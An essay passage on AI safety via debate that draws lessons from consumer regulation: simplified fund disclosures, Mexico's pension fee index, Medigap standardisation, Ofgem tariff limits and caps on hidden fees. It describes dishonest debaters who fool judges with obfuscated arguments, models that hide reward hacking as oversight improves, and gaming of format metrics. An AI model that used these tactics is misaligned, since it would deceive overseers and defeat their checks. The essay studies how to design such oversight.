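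Replacing the judge with a different model may help less. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts, with limited reasoning. The share of solutions that passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, but only 20 percent were correct. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong solutions, and a strict panel of three families accepted 55 percent of them.

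Retraining can also make the mistakes in dishonest arguments harder to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small model learned to recognise correct solutions to maths problems, and a larger one learned to write both honest and deceptive solutions. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool and the errors in the deceptive solutions became subtler. People with limited time got better at checking the honest solutions but worse at spotting the deceptive ones. A better AI judge therefore doesn't guarantee that people reading the same arguments will be harder to fool. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns more generally that a model may adapt to better oversight by redirecting or concealing its exploitation.

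Improving the judge does seem to make deception harder. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used a similar method in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. After they retrained the judge, the deceptive model needed more training steps to find convincing false solutions. They ran only two rounds and didn't test the results on people.

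Both methods retrain the judge using the true answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who knew them could train Alice on them directly. The judge would have to learn from easier questions, or from experts who may share its blind spots.

Seeing the true answers might not be enough for a judge to learn to handle obfuscated arguments either, because the judge would find out that the conclusion is false but not where the mistake is. The judge might learn only to distrust all fragile arguments, including honest ones.

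## Whether standard formats and simpler products work

Developers who can't train a judge quickly enough could instead change what debaters may write. Consumer regulators have long set similar rules for sellers. They have shortened documents, required firms to present offers in a common format, and limited which products firms may sell and which fees they may charge. The studies of these rules don't mention AI debate, so any lessons for debate come from how buyers and sellers reacted.

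### Shorter documents

American mutual funds give investors a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. Two thirds of investors don't read it before they buy. In December 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, proposed letting them send a summary of two to four pages instead, and later adopted the idea. The summary lists the fund's aims, fees, risks and past returns.

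Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 Harvard employees. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four real stock funds and another $100,000 among four real bond funds, and later received 0.1 percent of the value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. One group saw only the full prospectuses and another saw only the summaries. A third group saw the summaries and could ask for the full versions, which few people did.

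People with the summaries spent less time deciding but chose much the same investments. The funds they picked did not differ significantly from the other group's in average fees or past returns.

The experiment also tested whether people understood loads, which are one-off charges for buying or selling a fund. Half the participants would have their investment cashed in after a month, and half after a year. A load matters far more over a month, because the fund has little time to earn the money back. The people with one month still chose portfolios whose loads and redemption fees were 2 percentage points higher than they needed to be. That choice would be justified only if they expected their funds to beat the cheapest ones by an implausible 24 percentage points a year. People who read the summaries, which stated these charges, did no better.

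The researchers discarded 125 of their 314 original participants because of mistakes in the printed materials, though including them doesn't change the results much. The funds' fees were also fixed, so the experiment can't show how funds would respond to a shorter document. An earlier study by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano did find that a summary changed people's opinions by making them more sensitive to past performance. Its summaries were much briefer and compared each fund with similar ones. But the funds were fictional, and the participants had no money at stake.

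A summary of the bridge argument might likewise save the judge time without improving the verdict, because the words "assuming still air" are as easy to miss on one page as on forty. The judge could still use the saved time to decide more debates. Word limits like those on Bob's critiques are meant instead to stop a debater from winning by sheer length.

### One number for every offer

A regulator can also do the arithmetic for buyers. Mexico privatised its pensions in 1997 and let workers choose which firm would manage their savings. The firms charged a fee on each contribution, called a load, and an annual fee on the balance, so workers had to combine two percentages to find the cheapest firm. NBER's *Privatizing Social Security*, a summary of research by Justine Hastings, reports that the load averaged 23 percent and the annual fee 0.63 percent. With those fees, a deposit of 100 pesos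 earning a real return of 5 percent a year would be worth 95.4 pesos after five years, compared with about 128 pesos without fees. Five years after the launch, the firms were earning an average annual return of 39 percent on what they spent, even though many firms were selling nearly the same service.

In 2005 the government introduced an official index that combined the two fees into one number. Duarte and Hastings (2012), in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, used administrative records to study its effects. Workers responded to the index, but firms gamed it by changing the mix of their two fees, so a lower index did not necessarily mean a cheaper pension.

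Suppose, for example, that the index is the yearly cost of a reference account with a balance of 5,000 pesos and contributions of 1,000 pesos a year. A firm charges a 20 percent load and a 1 percent annual fee, so its index is 200 + 50 = 250 pesos. Its customers contribute the same amount but have balances of 15,000 pesos, so each pays 200 + 150 = 350. The firm then halves its load to 10 percent and raises the annual fee to 2.5 percent. Its index falls to 100 + 125 = 225, so the firm looks 10 percent cheaper, but its customers now pay 100 + 375 = 475, or 36 percent more.

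Before the index, a firm had little to gain from this change, but once buyers follow a single official number, the firm has a clear target. Debaters would have a similar target if a developer told the judge to score arguments by, for example, the share of claims with a supporting quotation. Alice could then raise her score by adding quotations to the 199 true steps, while leaving the false step, step 137, unchanged.

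### Standard products

American regulators went further than summarising different offers in an index when they standardised Medigap policies. These policies cover costs that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, leaves to the patient. Since 1992, insurers in most states have had to choose from a short list of standard policies, originally ten, each known by a letter. Policies with the same letter offer the same benefits, so a buyer only has to compare their prices.

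Prices for identical policies still varied widely. *Price Variation in Markets with Homogeneous Goods* (Maestas, Schroeder and Goldman, 2009) found that differences between the insurers did not explain all of the variation. It fitted a search model to the prices and estimated that looking for another quote cost buyers $72 on average. The paper also argues that insurance is complicated enough to make people rely on agents, who don't necessarily lead them to the lowest price. Even with standard products, then, insurers were in much the same position as the two sellers in the search model, who charged different prices for the same thing because some buyers didn't look around.

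In 2010, Massachusetts standardised the plans on its health insurance exchange, a state-run marketplace for private insurance. Before then, plans with the same overall generosity could leave the same patient with very different costs. According to a study that Heidhues and his co-authors cite, one diabetes patient's yearly costs could be $960 under one plan and $4,383 under another. The reform set common rules for how much patients pay towards their care within each tier of plans and changed how the exchange's website presented the choices.

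In slides published by the Department of Justice (2015), Ericson explains why it had been difficult to compare plans within a tier. The example is whether a $250 increase in the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts, is worth a 5-percentage-point decrease in coinsurance, the patient's share of later bills. For someone with a $1,000 deductible and 20 percent coinsurance, changing to $1,250 and 15 percent saves money only if their bills exceed $5,250 a year, and few people know in advance whether their bills will be that high.

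Ericson and Starc (2016), in *How product standardization affects choice*, compared purchases before and after the reform. Buyers chose more generous plans and different brands, but they did not become more sensitive to price. Using a statistical model, Ericson and Starc estimated that buyers chose more generous plans mostly because they weighed plan features differently, and chose different brands mostly because the plans on offer had changed. A hypothetical choice experiment produced similar results.

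The reform changed how people chose, though perhaps not through the format alone, since the website changed at the same time. It's unclear how insurers responded. According to the slides, a format can also push buyers in one direction, because calling a tier "gold" amounts to recommending it. A debate format could likewise sway the judge if it labelled one box "main evidence" and another "minor doubts", and Bob had to put his objection to step 137 in the second.

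### Fewer products

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried to make comparison easier by reducing the number of offers. From the end of 2013, its "simpler choices" rules limited each supplier to four main tariffs for each fuel.

In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, decided that the limit should be removed because it "limits competition and innovation". The CMA's *Modernising the Energy Market* (2016) describes the investigation behind this decision as the most wide-ranging review of the energy market since privatisation. Walker Morris' *The CMA’s final report in the energy market investigation*, a law firm's summary, reports that 70 percent of the six largest suppliers' household customers were still on standard variable tariffs, which cost more than other deals. In *Assessment of the impact of retail remedies on detriment*, the CMA expected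 parts of the rules to be formally withdrawn in 2017.

The CMA chose to strengthen price comparison websites instead. It wanted to let them access customers' meter numbers and negotiate exclusive deals with suppliers. A supplier limited to four tariffs has little room for exclusive deals. Uswitch (2016), a comparison website, reported that new offers appeared as soon as Ofgem began to relax the restrictions. Uswitch had a commercial interest in more deals, and a new deal isn't necessarily a better one, but the timing suggests that the limit had kept some offers off the market.

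Nobody can say with much confidence how the tariff limit affected prices, because it applied to every supplier at once and left no comparison group. EPRG's *Response to CMA on Supplemental Remedies* (2015), from energy researchers at Cambridge, argues that Ofgem's interventions since 2008 had such strong and widespread adverse effects that it was very difficult, perhaps impossible, to judge how the market would have looked without them. The British case is still good evidence of why a regulator abandoned such a rule.

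Smaller menus can help if someone removes the bad options. The economists Abaluck and Gruber found that giving people fewer health plans to choose from significantly reduced their costs. This was because the long menus contained worse plans on average, not because people chose worse from them. People also didn't make up for the worse plans by choosing more carefully. Under Ofgem's rule, each supplier decided which four tariffs to keep, so nothing ensured that the bad ones were dropped.

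A limit on the number of arguments has the same weakness. If the rules allow Alice four arguments, she will keep the four the judge finds most persuasive, much as Milgrom's seller reports only the most flattering facts. The limit would be more useful if Bob or the judge chose which arguments she had to drop, though they would then need to know which ones were weak.

### Limits on the small print

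In *Browsing versus Studying*, Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi (2021) make a case for regulating secondary features, such as extra charges and contract terms. They argue that buyers with limited attention can either study one offer in full or browse several superficially. If a regulator limits the harm that the small print can do, buyers no longer have to study it and can use the time to compare firms.

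Suppose a phone contract costs $60 to supply and is worth $100 to a customer. Firms split the price into a headline price and extra charges. A customer who has seen one firm's headline price has time to check either that firm's extra charges or a rival's headline price, but not both.

Without regulation, buyers have to study the extra charges, because a firm could otherwise set them as high as it liked. No buyer has compared two firms, so every firm can charge the full $100, for instance $80 up front and $20 in extra charges. Cutting the up-front price to $69 would attract no one, because customers would suspect the firm of adding the difference to the extra charges.

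Now the regulator caps the extras at $30. This lowers the total price, even though firms were charging only $20 for extras. A firm that advertises $69 can now charge at most $99 in total, and customers know this without reading the small print. They switch to that firm, and competition pushes the total down to $60. Firms raise their extras to the full $30, which could look as if the cap had backfired, but they cut the headline price to $30.

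A cap on the total price works differently. If the regulator set it at $90, firms could still offset any cut in the headline price by raising the extras. Customers would keep studying, and everyone would pay $90. To bring the price down to $60, the regulator would have to know what the contract costs to supply and adjust the cap whenever that changed. The CMA's temporary price control for 4 million households with prepayment meters also limited what people paid directly. Those households had few offers to compare, so freeing their attention would have helped them less.

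Heidhues and colleagues accept that the basic model is extreme. If a firm can't set an up-front price below zero, a $70 cap on the extras leaves the total at $70. A cap far above $100 wouldn't help, because browsing would still be dangerous. When the hidden feature harms buyers more than it saves the seller, as with unsafe food, the limit has to be strict. They also found no direct evidence that people trade off studying against browsing, although several studies show that people search much less after looking at a few options.

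They cite Massachusetts as support because its reform also set minimum coverage levels. Before the reform, buyers might have avoided an unfamiliar insurer for fear of missing a gap in its coverage. Afterwards they responded more to the plans' financial features, as the theory predicts. But Ericson and Starc attribute most of the movement between brands to changes in the available plans, and buyers paid no more attention to premiums. The case supports the claim that limits on small print change what buyers look at, but it doesn't establish that insurers competed harder as a result.

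In their model, giving customers more information is no substitute for a cap. Customers fail to read the extra charges only because they lack the time, and an official description would give them more to read. A seal of approval takes less attention, but customers still have to check which products carry it. If a private company awards the seal, they also have to find out whether the company is trustworthy and what it tested.

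### Rules on hidden fees and unfair terms

A 1993 European directive comes close to capping the small print in standard consumer contracts. It in effect prohibits terms that are too unclear or surprising and also put the consumer at too great a disadvantage. It applies to individual terms, not to whether the overall price is fair. Heidhues and colleagues think their model explains this otherwise puzzling restriction, because consumers can safely compare headline prices only if individual terms are limited. Few people would protect themselves by reading the terms. In a study Heidhues and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.2 percent of software shoppers opened a licence agreement that was one click away.

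Newer rules concentrate on the headline price. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. In Britain, provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 that took effect in April 2025 impose a similar duty on consumer businesses more generally. The European Union's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to get the customer's express consent to any extra payment, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

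Such rules might reduce spending, since buyers in the StubHub experiment spent less when they saw the full price from the start. But a rule that requires firms to advertise mandatory fees doesn't cover optional ones. The hotel could still hide its $20 parking charge, because guests don't have to park there. Firms might also start calling a mandatory service optional.

In a debate, the headline is the short case each side makes, and the small print is the many steps that the judge never reads. The sensitivity limit resembles a cap on extra charges because it restricts how far a few unchecked mistakes can change the conclusion, which a limit on length does not do. The comparison isn't exact, since a customer knows that the extras cost at most $30, whereas the sensitivity limit only makes a false conclusion easier to expose, and someone still has to check the steps.

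### The debate formats tried by 2020

The OpenAI team's debate rules grew much as consumer rules did. Each time dishonest debaters found a trick, the team changed the format to stop it. Barnes and Christiano describe the rules in use when they published their work on obfuscated arguments.

To stop debaters from evading questions, the team replaced free text with structured claims. Each side stated a set of claims and could object to the other side's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater could no longer steer the judge away from a weak claim, because the opponent could make it the subject of the next round. The debaters also argued about which of two answers was better rather than whether a statement was true, because some statements, such as "The King of France is bald", are hard to call true or false.

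Under this structure, Alice could also mislead by making only true claims that together gave a false impression, because Bob had to choose one claim to dispute and each would survive. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had stated in that round. If all 200 steps of the bridge argument are true but assume still air, Bob can choose that question and explain that the steps don't show the bridge is safe. Of the format rules, this one deals most directly with the kind of omission sellers use to hide a fee.

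Dealing with ambiguous wording required cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. In the iceberg debate, Bob could ask Alice's copy whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air. If it says yes, he can attack the half of the argument that needs the other meaning. If its answers conflict, he can show the contradiction to the judge. Alice therefore does best to settle on one meaning from the start, which lets Bob know where to look for the flaw in her argument.

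A dishonest debater could also stall. When the rules chose at random which side would pick the next claim, the debater could keep returning to the same question, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. The team therefore required debaters to give up a small part of their score to continue a branch. If neither was willing, the debate ended, and if both were, chance decided who chose. If each choice takes away a twentieth of the points for a win, a debater who forces the same question 20 times gives up as many points as a win would earn.

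Probabilities needed a rule of their own. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, as Bob honestly reports, and Alice gives it 99.99 percent. If the judge simply rewards whoever was closer, Alice wins 98 percent of the time by exaggerating. The team used a scoring rule based on how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, Alice's average score relative to Bob's is:

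0.98 × ln(0.9999/0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ −0.09

Under the scoring rule, a debater who exaggerates her confidence in a claim gains a little if it is true and loses heavily if it is false, so she does better by not exaggerating. Mexico's fee index had no such safeguard, because a firm could improve its number without improving its offer. But the scoring rule only works for claims that the judge eventually settles.

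### Why obfuscated arguments survived

A dishonest debater can follow all of these rules for stating and disputing claims and still build an obfuscated argument. In Barnes and Christiano's explanation, the dishonest debater, Alice, chooses a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and would help her case if she could assume it. If her answer is wrong, the sub-claim should have about an even chance of being true. She defends it with further sub-claims of the same kind and continues until she has many useful assumptions, a few of them false.

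They also give a version in formal logic. Alice wants to prove F, which is false. She picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

(1) A is true.

(2) If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows that F is false but not whether A is true, so he can't tell which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim the same way by using another uncertain statement. That gives four claims, each equally likely to be the one that is false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, each with a 99.6 percent chance of being true.

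Alice has not evaded a question or changed the meaning of a word. If Bob questions an earlier copy of her, it can give the same answers she does. The standing question about implications doesn't help him either, because her claims would prove F if they were all true.

Medigap is probably the nearest consumer precedent for the format rules. Standardization gave plans with the same letter the same benefits, but buyers still had to look for the cheapest, and many didn't. Structured claims similarly make a debate easier to follow but don't identify the false step. However, a Medigap buyer could get another quote for about $72 worth of effort, while Bob may have no feasible way to find the flaw.

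The remaining option is to restrict the content of arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that developers would need either a limited class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or some reason to trust what a model has learned without checking it through debate. Later protocols with a sensitivity limit take the first approach.

### What the rules cost

Standardizing products deprives some buyers of the version they would prefer. Heidhues and colleagues describe a market where buyers have to study an offer to learn whether they would prefer its basic or its premium version. Banning the premium version lets buyers compare firms instead of studying one offer, but some of them would have been better off with the premium version. Suppose 30 of 100 buyers would value the premium version at $30 more than its extra cost. The ban eliminates $900 in value. If it also makes firms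 compete and cuts the price by $15, it moves $1,500 from sellers to buyers. Buyers gain as a group, though the 30 who wanted the premium version may not.

Requiring firms to offer a plain version alongside the others can prevent much of this loss. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, each firm must sell a "plain-vanilla" product without extra charges, and a customer can refuse any additions without reading about them. Suppose the product costs $60 to supply, the cap on extras is $20, and half the customers want the extras. Competition then brings the price of the plain version down to $50, and customers who take the extras pay $70. Customers who want something simple can safely ignore the rest of the offer, and the extras remain available to those who want them.

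Developers could try something similar in debate by making Alice defend a simple conclusion first, such as that the bridge is safe for cars in ordinary weather. If she can support it with a short argument that holds despite small errors, the judge could accept that conclusion without considering her longer argument about heavy lorries and storms. However, while a phone company can nearly always remove features from a contract, some conclusions have no simpler version that is still worth knowing.

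A banned argument can also be harder to replace than a banned product. A household that loses its favourite energy tariff can still get electricity on another one, but a judge cannot reach a true conclusion if the only argument for it is banned.

Even a rule about format can make an honest debater lose. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about icebergs, the debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined a particular claim, because the debater hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The debater could have repaired the argument by going back and discussing all the forces on the iceberg. A format that holds debaters to their first breakdown of a problem would have penalized this poor planning in the same way as dishonesty.

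The rules also become complicated. The team couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so it let debaters go back and change their answers after an unexpected reply, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Some physics questions were unclear, so someone who knew no more physics than the judge, and who didn't see the debate, answered questions about what they meant.

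Step-by-step formats are least suited to knowledge that wasn't reached by explicit reasoning. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model knows through reasoning from what it has learned by finding patterns in data, and debate checks only the reasoning. Rules that admit only explicit, checkable claims would exclude an expert's intuition, even if it had been reliable in the past.
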